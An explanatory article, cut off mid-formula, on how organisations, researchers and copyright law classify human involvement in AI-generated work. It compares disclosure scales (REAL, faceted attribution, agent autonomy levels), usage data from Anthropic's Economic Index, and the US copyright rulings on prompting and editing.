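# Classifying human involvement in AI-generated output: prompted, edited, reviewed, supervised and autonomous production

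## What is being classified, and why

Companies, publishers, laboratories and government agencies that use artificial intelligence (AI) to produce text, code, research or decisions increasingly state how much a person was involved. They usually describe the work as prompted, edited, reviewed, supervised or autonomous, or use similar terms such as "AI-assisted" and "human in the loop". Organisations define these terms for their own purposes, and their definitions often conflict. All of the terms describe what people did before, during and after an AI system produced an output (a text, an image, a program, a proof or a recommended decision).

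A consultancy might owe a client a ten-page report on the heat-pump market. In each case considered here, an AI system writes the first full draft, but the cases differ in how people are involved.

- (a) A consultant types a prompt and sends the result unread. The report is *prompted*: a person gave the instruction, the AI produced the output, and no person changed it afterwards.
- (b) She types the same prompt and rewrites what comes back. The report is *edited*: a person changed what the AI produced. (Text that a person wrote and an AI then changed is *AI-edited*, a different case with a similar name.)
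- (c) She types the prompt, checks the result against its sources, finds nothing wrong and approves it unchanged. The report is *reviewed*: a person examined the output before use and could change or reject it.
- (d) On the first of each month an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself, writes the report and sends it. A manager can open the agent's log and stop it. The report is *supervised*: a person oversees the process and can step in, without necessarily examining each output.
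- (e) The same agent publishes the report on the firm's website and nobody watches. The report is *autonomous*: the AI carries the work from start to release with little or no human involvement.

Cases (a) and (c) can produce identical files. This happens when the consultant in (c) spends an afternoon checking the report against the sources and finds nothing to correct. Someone who receives the ten pages cannot tell whether she did that or, as in (a), checked nothing. Even a perfect AI detector would not help, since an AI wrote both reports. It is also hard to tell from a text alone whether an AI wrote it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, holds that no reliable method exists for distinguishing AI-written from human-written text after the fact. It cites detectors that misclassified more than half of a set of essays by non-native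 English writers as AI-generated, and a classifier that a major AI developer withdrew for low accuracy.

The category therefore has to come from a record that somebody kept. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), which proposes a procedure for checking AI-produced research results, suggests that journals ask for such records. For each claim, readers could then see how it was checked (by formal proof, by computation or not at all) and which decisions people made.

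### Making and checking

"Prompted" and "edited" describe who made the output, "reviewed" and "supervised" describe who checked it, and "autonomous" describes both. The report in (c) is therefore both prompted and reviewed. The report in (b) is edited but not necessarily checked, because the consultant can rewrite every sentence and still leave a wrong sales figure on page six.

*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) treats Generation and Evaluation as two facets, meaning separate questions about the same text. It warns against assuming that a polished text has been reviewed, or that a reviewed text was written by a human.

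Many labels in use combine the question of who wrote the output with the question of whether anyone checked it. *picoclaw*, an open-source software project whose rules *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) quotes, requires every contributor to choose one of three descriptions. "Fully AI-generated" means that the AI wrote the code and the contributor reviewed and validated it. "Mostly AI-generated" means that the contributor made significant modifications to an AI draft, and "Mostly Human-written" means that the contributor led. None of these descriptions fits a contributor who submits AI-written code without reading it. If a contributor modified a draft and chooses "Mostly AI-generated", the maintainers can't tell from the label whether anyone checked the rest.

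Researchers have the same difficulty when they study disclosure. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) asked survey participants when authors in computer science should disclose AI use, and gave them two levels of human involvement. "High" meant that the author supplied most of the contribution and initiative and closely verified the AI's output. "Low" meant that the AI supplied most of both and the author verified loosely. Case (c), where the AI wrote everything and a person verified it closely, fits neither level. Because each level combines contribution with verification, the answers cannot show whether participants cared about the AI's authorship or about the weak verification.

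*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) compares earlier frameworks for describing joint work by people and AI, and finds that many treat originality, effort and initiative separately. In case (b), the consultant may have put in most of the effort while the structure and argument came from the AI.

Checking can also involve AI, so a review can itself be classified by how it was produced and checked. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) sorts its referee reports by how the reviewers produced them: without material AI help, with disclosed AI help, or by independently checking and adopting an AI-led analysis.

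### Nominal and substantive review

Case (c) covers both careful and cursory review. Suppose the consultant has one hour to review eleven such reports, so she scrolls through each and clicks "approve". The firm's records now list all eleven as reviewed, just as they would if she had spent a day on each.

A *substantive review* is a review by someone with the competence, information, time and authority to find errors and act on them. A *nominal review* is a recorded review that had little chance of finding an error or changing the output. Lacking any one of the four conditions is enough to make a review nominal. The hurried consultant lacks time, a colleague who knows nothing about heat pumps lacks competence, one who cannot open the cited sources lacks information, and a junior colleague who is not allowed to delay the delivery lacks authority. A review that finds nothing can still be substantive,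 because the definitions depend on the chance of catching an error. This also makes the distinction hard to apply, because that chance is not recorded in the file.

*Flow-by-Flow* describes how institutions slide from one kind to the other. When reviewers have more work than they can handle, they keep approving submissions and reporting throughput as before. Some approve or reject submissions in batches with little or no examination. Others judge by signals other than content, such as the applicant's affiliation or reputation. The paper describes this mechanism without measuring how common it is, but the mechanism explains why an outsider would see nothing wrong.

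The audit of OpenAI's proofs sets a stricter standard, which it calls "human-accountable assessment". An identifiable person must take responsibility for the final judgment and must have checked the mathematics thoroughly enough to support it. A signature is enough to show who is responsible. Whether that person checked the mathematics thoroughly enough is much harder to establish, and it matters more for distinguishing nominal from substantive review.

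A thorough check can also test the wrong thing. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* points out that a passing check certifies the artefact checked, which may differ from the author's claim. For example, software that confirms every source in the heat-pump report exists does not show whether those sources support the sentences that cite them.

### Four reasons to classify

Organisations classify human involvement for at least four reasons: to assign responsibility, inform readers, settle ownership and measure how much work AI does. They divide the five cases differently for each reason.

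If the sales figure on page six is wrong, who must answer for it depends on whether the report falls on the (c) or the (d) side of the classification. In (a), (b) and (c), the consultant sent the report, so her firm can hold her to account whether or not she read it. In (d) and (e), no person decided to send this particular report, so responsibility has to fall on the manager or whoever set up the agent, and either may dispute it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) raised the same problem for autonomous weapons, arguing that it would be difficult and arguably unfair to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable for what such a weapon did.

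Readers have a more practical reason to want a classification, which is to decide how carefully to check a text. *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* (2026), a proposed disclosure scheme, gives this as its purpose, and *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) finds the same rationale in open-source projects, where disclosure helps maintainers verify contributions. Saying only that AI was used helps little. The REAL paper cites industry analyses in which up to 74% of newly published web pages contain some AI-generated content, a figure that covers everything from light assistance to wholesale generation. For readers, (c) differs from the other four cases because only there can they count on someone having compared the text with its sources. A client who saw "written by AI" on (c) and no label on (b) would probably double-check (c), even though (b) needs it more.

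When the question is ownership, only (b) differs from the other cases. United States copyright law requires a human author, so it may protect the parts the consultant rewrote, though how much rewriting is enough is disputed. Her afternoon of checking in (c) may have been valuable to the client, but it added no expression of her own.

The fourth purpose is measurement. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) argues that evaluations of AI should consider both the quality of the result and the human labour involved. It reports that most evaluations in data science cover either assistants that follow a person's steps or fully autonomous agents, and nothing in between. If we count hours of human work, (b) and (c) belong together, apart from (a), (d) and (e), and (c) may even take more hours than (b). But (c) belongs with (a), (d) and (e) if we instead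 count the share of words the AI wrote, which leaves (b) on its own. A firm could therefore accurately report quite different degrees of automation for the same month's work, depending on the measure it used.

### Older scales and the operator on watch

Engineers were grading the division of labour between people and machines decades before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and their ten levels of automation became the best-known scale of this kind. In the usual modern wording, the computer gives no help at level 1 and suggests one action at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto it. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it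 informs the person only if asked, and at level 10 it decides and acts without regard to anyone.

In the heat-pump example, case (c) resembles level 5, case (d) with its log resembles level 8, and case (e) is level 10. But level 5 covers both considered and reflexive approval, and the scale has no obvious place for the consultant in (b), who rewrites the machine's proposal.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaces the single scale of automation with a separate scale for each of four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, an agent might gather the market data and draft the report alone, while a person decides whether to send it. These separate scales resemble the facets that newer proposals use.

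The most familiar scale is the one for cars. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the vehicle engineering body SAE, defines six levels, from no automation at level 0 to full automation at level 5. SAE's public chart (2021) describes the driver's duties at each level. With the driver support features of levels 0 to 2, the driver must supervise constantly. At level 3 the driver must take over when the feature requests it, and at levels 4 and 5 the feature never makes that request. An earlier summary table, SAE's *Automated driving*, breaks the levels down by who steers and controls speed, who monitors the road, and who takes over when something goes wrong.

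The 2021 standard bases its levels on the role that the system's design assigns to the driver, regardless of what the driver actually does. Someone who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. This rule is sensible for classifying cars, but applied to the heat-pump report, it would put the consultant who clicked "approve" eleven times in the same class as the one who read the sources.

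Military writers prefer to describe human involvement in terms of the loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the term to a 1965 review for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. By 2012 there were three classes, which Human Rights Watch defined for weapons: with a human *in* the loop, a weapon uses force only on a human command; with a human *on* the loop, it acts under an operator who can override it; and with a human *out of* the loop, it acts without any human input. Human Rights Watch also counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter.

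DiNapoli objects that a person's position depends on how one defines the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop covers all of driving, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. He adds that the concept sets no threshold for the quality of human involvement. Case (a) supports his objection. The person who gave the command seems to be in the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general whom DiNapoli cites, regards a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop.

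These schemes were developed for continuous tasks that an operator monitored. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the typical job as one with very high responsibility and very little to do. In undersea systems of the period, an operator could take control mid-task by pulling a control stick or pressing a stop button. The operator was present while the machine worked and had to respond to failures during the task.

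A finished document has no such period. A wrong figure on page six goes unnoticed until a reader checks it against the source. There may be several checkers or none, and a checker may never have met the author or may read the text a week after it was produced. A driving level belongs to the feature in use, but the category of a document can't belong to the tool, because the same language model can produce all five versions of the heat-pump report. Only case (d) has anything like an operator on watch. Designers of disclosure schemes have still borrowed the idea of driving levels. *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* explicitly models its spectrum of content creation on the car industry's move away from the all-or-nothing term "self-driving".

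## How the scales are built

### One scale: the REAL rating

*The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* comes from Real Good AI, a non-profit organisation, and covers text, images, audio, video and software. Like the scale for cars, it has six levels:

- Level 0 (No AI): a person made the content without AI tools.
- Level 1 (Automation): AI only refined the work, for example by checking spelling and grammar or cleaning up audio. The ideas, structure and presentation came from a person.
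- Level 2 (Brainstorming): AI supplied ideas, an outline or summaries of outside material, and a person wrote the final version.
- Level 3 (Moderate AI): the work contains generated parts, but they are not its main focus and do not alter its core meaning.
- Level 4 (Major AI): AI contributed as much as a human co-author would, or substantially changed what the work means.
- Level 5 (Full AI): the work came entirely from prompts, or someone copied a whole document from a language model, "regardless of subsequent human editing".

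Creators find the level themselves by answering the yes-or-no questions in a flowchart. The heat-pump reports in (a), (b) and (c) are all at level 5 because a language model wrote the whole draft, whether the consultant then did nothing, rewrote the text or spent an afternoon checking it. The agent's reports in (d) and (e) are also at level 5. If the consultant had asked the model only for an outline and written the ten pages herself, the report would be at level 2. Two reports with nearly the same wording can therefore be three levels apart because one began as a complete AI draft and the other as an AI outline.

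One argument for ignoring later editing is that nobody then has to decide how much rewriting turns an AI draft into a person's text. Another is that the first draft settles things an editor may never revisit, such as which topics the report covers and which figures it relies on.

But the levels are also meant to show readers how much risk they run. The REAL paper states that the opportunity for bias, invented facts and loss of human agency grows from level 1 to level 5. The rule works badly for that purpose because it gives the carefully checked report in (c) the same warning as the unread one in (a).

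The paper's examples from research do mention checking. At level 4, the AI's share of the work requires "intensive validation and editing from the human team". At level 5, people only set the initial parameters and check the formatting. A paper that an agent wrote alone and a team then validated line by line fits neither example, though by the definitions it belongs at level 5.

### Several facets

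In *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, Geraldo Xexéo gives each text a separate level on each of several facets, because he thinks no single scale can capture the relevant distinctions. The three facets in his core model are Form, Generation and Evaluation.

Form describes how the text changed after the first version. It runs from no change (F0) through corrections to spelling (F1), grammar (F2) and local style (F3) to restructuring the whole argument (F4). Generation describes how the text was produced, and Evaluation describes how it was checked.

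An extended model adds three facets. Intent is the reason for using AI: none or unspecified (I0), correcting language (I1), transforming existing text (I2), producing new text (I3) or helping with the ideas and argument (I4). Control describes who directed the work. Traceability is how well someone could reconstruct the process. It ranges from no record (T0), through informal notes (T1), available prompts (T2) and full logs with intermediate versions (T3), to a record that outsiders can verify (T4).

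The levels of Generation, Evaluation and Control matter most for telling the consultant's reports apart:

| Level | Generation (G) | Evaluation (E) | Control (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person wrote everything | Nobody reviewed the text | A person controlled everything |
| 1 | AI completed phrases or made small suggestions | Only automated tools checked it | AI worked under narrow constraints |
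| 2 | AI wrote from a simple prompt | A person reviewed selected parts or aspects | A person guided the interaction with the AI |
| 3 | AI wrote from a detailed prompt | A person reviewed the entire text | AI produced most of the content; a person selected or approved it |
| 4 | AI wrote in a conversation with repeated corrections | Several people, an expert or an independent check validated it | A largely autonomous pipeline did the work |
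| 5 | AI wrote in a designed process with several steps | | |

If the consultant's prompt was short, her three reports come out as follows:

| Case | REAL | Form | Generation | Evaluation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) sent unread | 5 | F0 | G2 | E0 | C3 |
| (b) rewritten | 5 | F4 | G2 | E2 or E3 | C2 or C3 |
| (c) checked, sent unchanged | 5 | F0 | G2 | E3 | C3 |

The facets record what REAL loses. Evaluation alone separates (a) from (c), and Form marks (b) as the only report whose text changed.

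Report (b) is hard to code. The consultant had to read every sentence to rewrite it, which suggests E3, but she may not have checked any figures against their sources. For Control, neither C2 nor C3 fits a heavy rewrite after a single prompt, because C2 covers an exchange that a person steered throughout and C3 covers text that a person modified lightly at most. Form doesn't record who made the changes, so F4 could mean that the consultant restructured the AI's draft (edited) or that the AI restructured it at her request.

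A bigger weakness is that the middle levels of Evaluation measure how much of the text a person reviewed but not how well. The consultant who scrolled through eleven reports in an hour could claim E3, full human review, for each. Xexéo's own article illustrates the problem. He wrote it in a long conversation with an AI system and rates it E3 because, he explains, he reviewed its conceptual structure and main claims, but his definitions classify a review of selected aspects as E2.

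The two designs also rank AI involvement differently. Suppose the model proposes the report's argument and structure, and the consultant writes every sentence. This is level 2 on the REAL scale, near the bottom, but I4 on Xexéo's Intent facet, the top, because he holds that AI may have shaped the conceptual architecture of a work even if a person rewrites all of it. REAL mostly measures who produced the finished content, which is sensible for a reader worried about invented figures. A university that wants to know whose idea a thesis was would learn more from Intent.

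The core model allows 150 combinations of levels and the extended one 18,750. No rule ranks them, so there is no way to tell whether a text at G4 and C2 involves more AI than one at G2 and C3. Xexéo concedes that more facets require more decisions, which bring inconsistency, fatigue and false precision. For everyday use, he recommends only the three core facets and suggests software that turns the codes into sentences. A REAL mark is a single number on the title page, so it needs neither of these simplifications.

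### The role left to the user

REAL and the facets describe a finished product. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify the agent instead, by the role that its design leaves to the user. They illustrate the roles with a research report much like the consultant's. The agent always has the same model, the same tools and the same request, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. Only the user's role changes:

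- Level 1, operator: the user plans the work, searches and reads. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a page on request or completes lines of code.
- Level 2, collaborator: the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and keeps some of the tasks, such as analysing the data. The user can take over the agent's work at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads and asks the user which literature to explore and whether its references are reliable. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to edit the text directly.
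- Level 4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it cannot continue alone or needs permission for a consequential action. In the example it asks for login details and for confirmation of the report's format.
- Level 5, observer: the agent does everything. The user can read its log and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues use this example to argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action, while an agent that can only do calculations has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. On this view, a better model may make an approval step less useful, but removing the step is still the company's decision, and the company can't explain it by saying that the model has improved.

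Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's capability from the autonomy its developer designs into it. The distinction is convincing as a point about definitions, but their proposed method for measuring the levels, assisted evaluation, mixes the two. An agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help, and if it reaches the required success rate, it is at level 5. If it fails, a person helps a little more in each round, starting with approvals and rejections, until the agent succeeds. The help it needed determines its level. A weak agent built to run unattended would fail the first round and get a lower level, although nobody designed it to ask for help. Feng and colleagues present the method as a sketch and report no trial of it.

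Other frameworks have nonetheless adopted the levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, uses all five and requires stricter controls at the higher ones.

In the heat-pump reports, the manager in (d) is an observer, despite being able to open the agent's log and stop it. Many organisations would describe that agent as supervised, but on this scale it is fully autonomous, at the same level as the one in (e) that nobody watches. The scale does not count the check in (c) if it happens after the AI has finished and outside the agent's workflow.

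Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI, so even at a low level such as level 1, the agent's operator may be another agent rather than a person.

The role names can also mislead. On this scale, the consultant is the user, whom the agent asks for advice, but a reader could easily take "AI consultant" to mean that the AI gives the advice. A firm that writes "AI consultant, level 3" in a contract should specify whether the consultant is the user or the AI.

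### Who assigns the category

Most schemes leave the rating to the person who made the work. That person knows best how it was made, but may misremember the process or have reasons to make it look better. The REAL paper acknowledges that its scale depends on honest and accurate self-assessment.

A teacher can also set the category in advance. The Artificial Intelligence Assessment Scale, which Xexéo discusses, sets levels of AI use that students may reach in an assignment, from none to full integration. Its levels are permissions, unlike those of the other scales here, so a student who was allowed to use AI throughout may have written every word herself.

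Logs depend less on memory. Software can save prompts, drafts and the name of the model. It can also embed a signed record of a file's origin in the file itself, using a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The REAL paper argues that compression or conversion to another format can strip these embedded records, and that they do not suit plain text.

Another limit would remain even with better technology for tracking files. Logs can distinguish (b) from (a) because a rewrite creates new versions. But a check that finds nothing to change creates none, so the file histories of (a) and (c) could be identical even at Xexéo's highest level of Traceability, unless someone also recorded the checking.

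The third method is to have an AI model read transcripts of people's conversations with AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does this on a large scale for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Claude answers set questions about anonymised transcripts. The Index sorts the conversations into five types and groups the types under two headings.

Automation covers *directive* conversations, in which the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth ("translate this document"), and *feedback loops*, in which the user asks for an edit and then for adjustments to it. Augmentation covers *task iteration*, *learning* and *validation*. In validation, the user gets feedback from Claude; the term does not refer to a person checking Claude's work.

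In January 2025, 56% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, counted as augmentation and 41% as automation. By August automation was slightly ahead, at 49% to 47%. By November augmentation led again, at 52% to 45%, according to the Index report *Economic primitives* by Anthropic (2026). Anthropic (2026) found in its next report, *Learning curves*, that augmentation had risen slightly again by February 2026. The trade site PPC Land puts augmentation's February share at 53%.

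These swings are hard to read as changes in how much people trust AI. Anthropic suggests that new product features, such as file creation and persistent memory, may have caused part of the shift in November.

Readers can also learn little about review from the figures. Suppose the consultant types her prompt into Claude, copies the report into a word processor and closes the chat. The transcripts for (a), (b) and (c) are then identical, so all three count as directive and hence as automation. The rewriting in (b) happens in the word processor and the checking in (c) happens in the cited sources, so neither is available to any classifier.

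The opposite error is also possible. If she spends an hour developing the report with Claude section by section but never opens a source, the conversation looks like task iteration and counts as augmentation. The share of automation can therefore be higher or lower than the share of unreviewed work.

In its June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had been unable to see what happens outside Claude sessions, and it linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 users. The published results cover topics such as job security, pay, skills and expectations, but not how people check Claude's output.

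The June report also rates Claude's autonomy, or how much it decides on its own, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). This differs from automation, which here means that the user contributed little. Translation is among the outputs with the lowest autonomy, because the source text leaves Claude few choices, yet "translate this document" is Anthropic's example of a directive request. The same conversation can therefore count as automated and as low in autonomy.

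The autonomy ratings offer some evidence that design matters separately from capability. Conversations in Claude Code, a product built for longer tasks, scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in Anthropic's chat service and its Cowork product. Claude Code users choose more capable models more often, but Anthropic still found a gap of 0.26 points among conversations that used the same class of model, Sonnet.

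In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, compared with a single human prompt in Claude Code. But people choose which product to use, and those who want to delegate may prefer Claude Code, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of product design.

### Units, agreement and validation

A scheme's result depends on the unit it rates. REAL rates a whole work. The work's creator rates the text, images and sound separately, and the work takes the highest of those levels. In the REAL paper's example, a video game with human-written code and human-made 3D models is at level 4 because AI generated its background music. By the same rule, a report that a person researched and wrote would take its level from an AI-generated picture on the cover.

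Xexéo allows the unit being coded to be anything from a paragraph to a whole document. He codes a whole document by its dominant process, so the summary may omit one AI-generated page among ten.

Neither the average nor the typical level of review is a suitable measure of checking, because a reader who wants to rely on a report needs to know about its least-checked part. If the consultant verified nine pages but skipped page six, with its wrong sales figure, either measure would wrongly reassure the client about that page. Coding each paragraph would solve this, but a ten-page report would need several dozen ratings.

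The unit being classified can also change even when people's behaviour doesn't. Claude Code splits a programming job into smaller requests to the model, and the Economic Index labels these as distinct tasks in its data on business and developer use, even if the programmer handed over the job in a single sentence. Anthropic reports that automation fell sharply in those data between November 2025 and February 2026, and PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified.

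Whatever the unit, a classification is useful only if different people would assign the same category. The usual test is to have two raters code the same items independently and measure how often they agree, correcting for chance. Xexéo calls for such tests of his facets but reports none, and the REAL paper reports none for its levels.

The scales' own examples suggest where raters would disagree. REAL puts grammar correction with a tool such as Grammarly at level 1, but a request to a language model to "lightly edit this paragraph for spelling, grammar, clarity and conciseness" at level 3. Two authors who fix much the same sentences could therefore be two levels apart because they used different software, and an author whose grammar checker runs on a language model could defend either level. Xexéo codes the Traceability of his own article as T2 in one place and T3 in another, so other people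 rating it would probably be even less consistent.

A scheme needs validation, meaning evidence that its categories match what people did, as well as agreement between raters. Two raters who follow the REAL flowchart should both put (a) and (c) at level 5, but the client couldn't tell from their agreement which report to trust. Anthropic has begun to validate the newer measures in its Index, including the autonomy rating, by comparing them with external benchmarks. It describes them as "directionally accurate", which makes them better suited to comparing groups of conversations than to judging a single one.

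Xexéo also points to DAISY, a form for disclosing AI use in academic writing. Its developers evaluated it with authors and found that a structured form can make disclosures more complete without necessarily making authors less comfortable. But a complete disclosure may still be false. To check whether disclosures are accurate, researchers would have to observe people at work, including after they close the chat, and compare what they saw with the category each person chose.

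## Prompted or edited: how much human change counts

The consultant sends report (a) exactly as the AI wrote it and rewrites report (b). Many cases lie between these two. She might write a three-page prompt, regenerate the report thirty times, reorder its sections or correct one number. Copyright authorities, publishers and picture agencies disagree about which of these count as contributing to the result.

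### What copyright protects

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) gives the most detailed official reasoning. It starts from two long-established rules. The first is that copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words, lines or sounds of a work, but not ideas or facts. The second is that copyright requires originality, and in *Feist* (1991) the Supreme Court held that hard work alone, the "sweat of the brow", does not earn protection. Someone claiming copyright in AI output therefore has to show that they determined some of its expression.

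The US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give a person enough control to be the author of the output, "given current generally available technology". It compared the user with someone who commissions an artist. In a dispute over a sculpture, the courts treated the sculptor as an author, but held that the non-profit that ordered the work was not a joint author just because it had conceived the work and given detailed suggestions. In another case, a plaintiff who told a printer in specific detail how to prepare a set of maps was the author, because the printer only transcribed what he received. So the test is whether the person or system carrying out the instructions still has expressive choices to make.

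To show that AI systems make such choices, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also specified the weather, the lighting, the focus and "highly detailed wood". Gemini included the cat and the pipe but left out the detailed wood. It also filled in what the prompt had not specified, including the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, Gemini produced a very different cat.

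In the Office's view, revising a prompt many times does not help establish authorship, because each attempt only produces another chance result. Some commenters on the Office's inquiry disagreed, arguing that a user who keeps revising until the output is right resembles a painter who keeps dabbing at the canvas, and that accepting the result is a creative act. The law professor Daniel Gervais replied that someone who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery has not become its author.

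Other critics, including Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, made a stronger case that a sufficiently detailed prompt can make the output reflect the user's own conception, and that the user should then count as its author. Several commenters added that copyright already protects works shaped partly by chance. Jackson Pollock did not control where every drop of paint landed, and a wildlife photographer with a fixed camera does not control when an animal walks past. The U.S. Copyright Office answered that Pollock chose the colours, layers and texture and applied the paint himself, and that the photographer chose the angle, location and exposure.

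This answer is persuasive for the systems the Office described. A photographer's choice of angle determines part of every picture, whereas the request for detailed wood determined nothing. But the argument depends on how well AI systems follow instructions, which can change. The Office accepts that better control might one day call for a different conclusion, and adds that systems which rewrite prompts automatically could reduce the user's control.

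People have a better claim to copyright when their own work is visible in the output. The artist Kris Kashtanova gave an AI system a hand-drawn face with roses growing from it and asked for a photorealistic version. The outline, the features and the arrangement of the flowers were still visible, so the Copyright Office registered the image, but only for the drawing that remained perceptible. It refused to register an image in which an AI painting app had redone an applicant's photograph in the style of van Gogh, because the photograph was not clearly visible in the result.

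People can also add authorship after the AI has finished. Copyright can cover their changes if the changes are original enough, and it can cover a creative selection or arrangement of AI material, though an arrangement of only two or three elements is generally too slight. In the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, it covers the human-written text and the author's selection and arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual pictures, which the image generator Midjourney produced. A competitor could therefore copy any paragraph of report (b) that the consultant did not change.

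The US Copyright Office sets no minimum percentage of human work and decides case by case. Applicants must disclose any AI material that is more than trivial and describe their own contribution. PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted* points out that this system depends largely on applicants' honesty. The Office registered one comic book before discovering that it contained AI images.

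Other countries give more weight to prompting. The U.S. Copyright Office describes a 2023 case in which the Beijing Internet Court protected an image made with the generator Stable Diffusion, because the user had chosen more than 150 prompts and then made adjustments. Japanese guidelines consider the content of the prompts, the number of attempts, the selection among outputs and any later corrections. A British statute from 1988 protects computer-generated works that have no human author and assigns them to whoever made the necessary arrangements, though nobody has yet tested how it applies to generative AI. The unedited report in (a) might therefore have a copyright owner in Britain but not in the United States.

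### Thaler and Allen

Two American lawsuits test these rules, and only one has ended. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied in 2018 to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, an image he said his AI system had created independently. The Office refused, and a federal court upheld the refusal in 2023. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit agreed in 2025, holding that a human being must author a work in the first instance. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, as Newsmax's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Dispute Over AI Material* (2026) reported.

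The Supreme Court refused to hear the case, which left the lower ruling in place without endorsing it, although PC Gamer wrote that the Court had affirmed the Office's position. The lower ruling is also narrow. Thaler named the machine as the author and claimed no creative part for himself, so his image belongs with the autonomous report in (e). According to the National Law Review's *OUTPUT v. INPUT*, the appeals court expressly declined to decide what happens when a person claims authorship and used AI as a tool.

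*Allen v. Perlmutter* raises the question of how much human change counts. Jason Allen made an image with Midjourney, using more than 600 text prompts according to the law firm McBrayer, and then edited it in Photoshop. He sued in September 2024, after the U.S. Copyright Office had rejected his application three times. In August 2025 he asked the federal court in Colorado for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The government also asked for summary judgment in the Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which it filed on 16 January.

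Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art Recent Cases Ask Courts to Draw the Line* summarises both sides of Allen's dispute with the Copyright Office. Allen argues that the Office applies a double standard by requiring AI users to show precise control while granting photographers copyright even when chance shapes the picture. The government replies that his prompts were ideas, which Midjourney then turned into expression. It adds that he could have registered his Photoshop work by disclaiming the AI-generated parts, but he declined.

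The two sides therefore disagree much less about editing than about prompting. If Allen loses, people who edit AI output can still register their edits. If he wins, the courts will have to decide how many prompts, or how detailed a prompt, make someone an author, and a count of 600 prompts is little help in deciding either. *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) reports that the case was still pending in late November 2026.

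### Labels that record the origin

Amazon avoids the question of how much editing is enough. In 2023 it began to require authors who use Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service, to disclose "AI-generated" content but not "AI-assisted" content. Its rules defined text, images or translations as AI-generated if an AI tool created them, even if the author made substantial edits afterwards. Content was AI-assisted if the author created it and used AI only to suggest ideas or to edit, refine or check the work.

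Amazon's rule classifies a text by who made the first version, much as the REAL scale keeps a complete AI draft at level 5 whatever happens to it later. Report (b) is therefore AI-generated under Amazon's rule, even if the consultant replaced every sentence and could claim copyright in all of them. Conversely, an author who writes a chapter and has an AI rephrase all of it can call it AI-assisted and disclose nothing, though American copyright would cover only what remains of her own expression. Amazon's rule and the REAL scale both depend on authors being honest, since only they have seen the first draft.

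News and picture agencies use finer labels. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news media, maintains a list of "digital source types" that software can write into a file. One covers media created by a generative AI model. Another covers composites, such as a photograph in which AI has filled in a missing corner. A third covers media that people have corrected or enhanced with non-generative tools.

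A label of this kind describes a finished image in one word or phrase, so it cannot show that an AI made the picture and a person then repainted half of it. The C2PA standard can record both steps. Its signed records, stored inside the file, list actions such as creating, opening or editing the file, and can attach an IPTC source type to an action. For example, a record might show that a generative model created an image on Monday and that someone edited it in other software on Tuesday.

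A log entry showing that someone edited an image on Tuesday could refer to a slight change in brightness or a day's repainting, unless the software also saves the details. Even full details would describe only the change, not why the person made it or whether she noticed an extra finger on the subject's left hand and left it there.

### Measuring the human share

If labels cannot give the size of a contribution, perhaps a formula can. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose one based on information theory, in which a text carries more information the less predictable it is. They define the human contribution, φ, as

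φ = I(x; y) / I(y)

The symbols have the following meanings:

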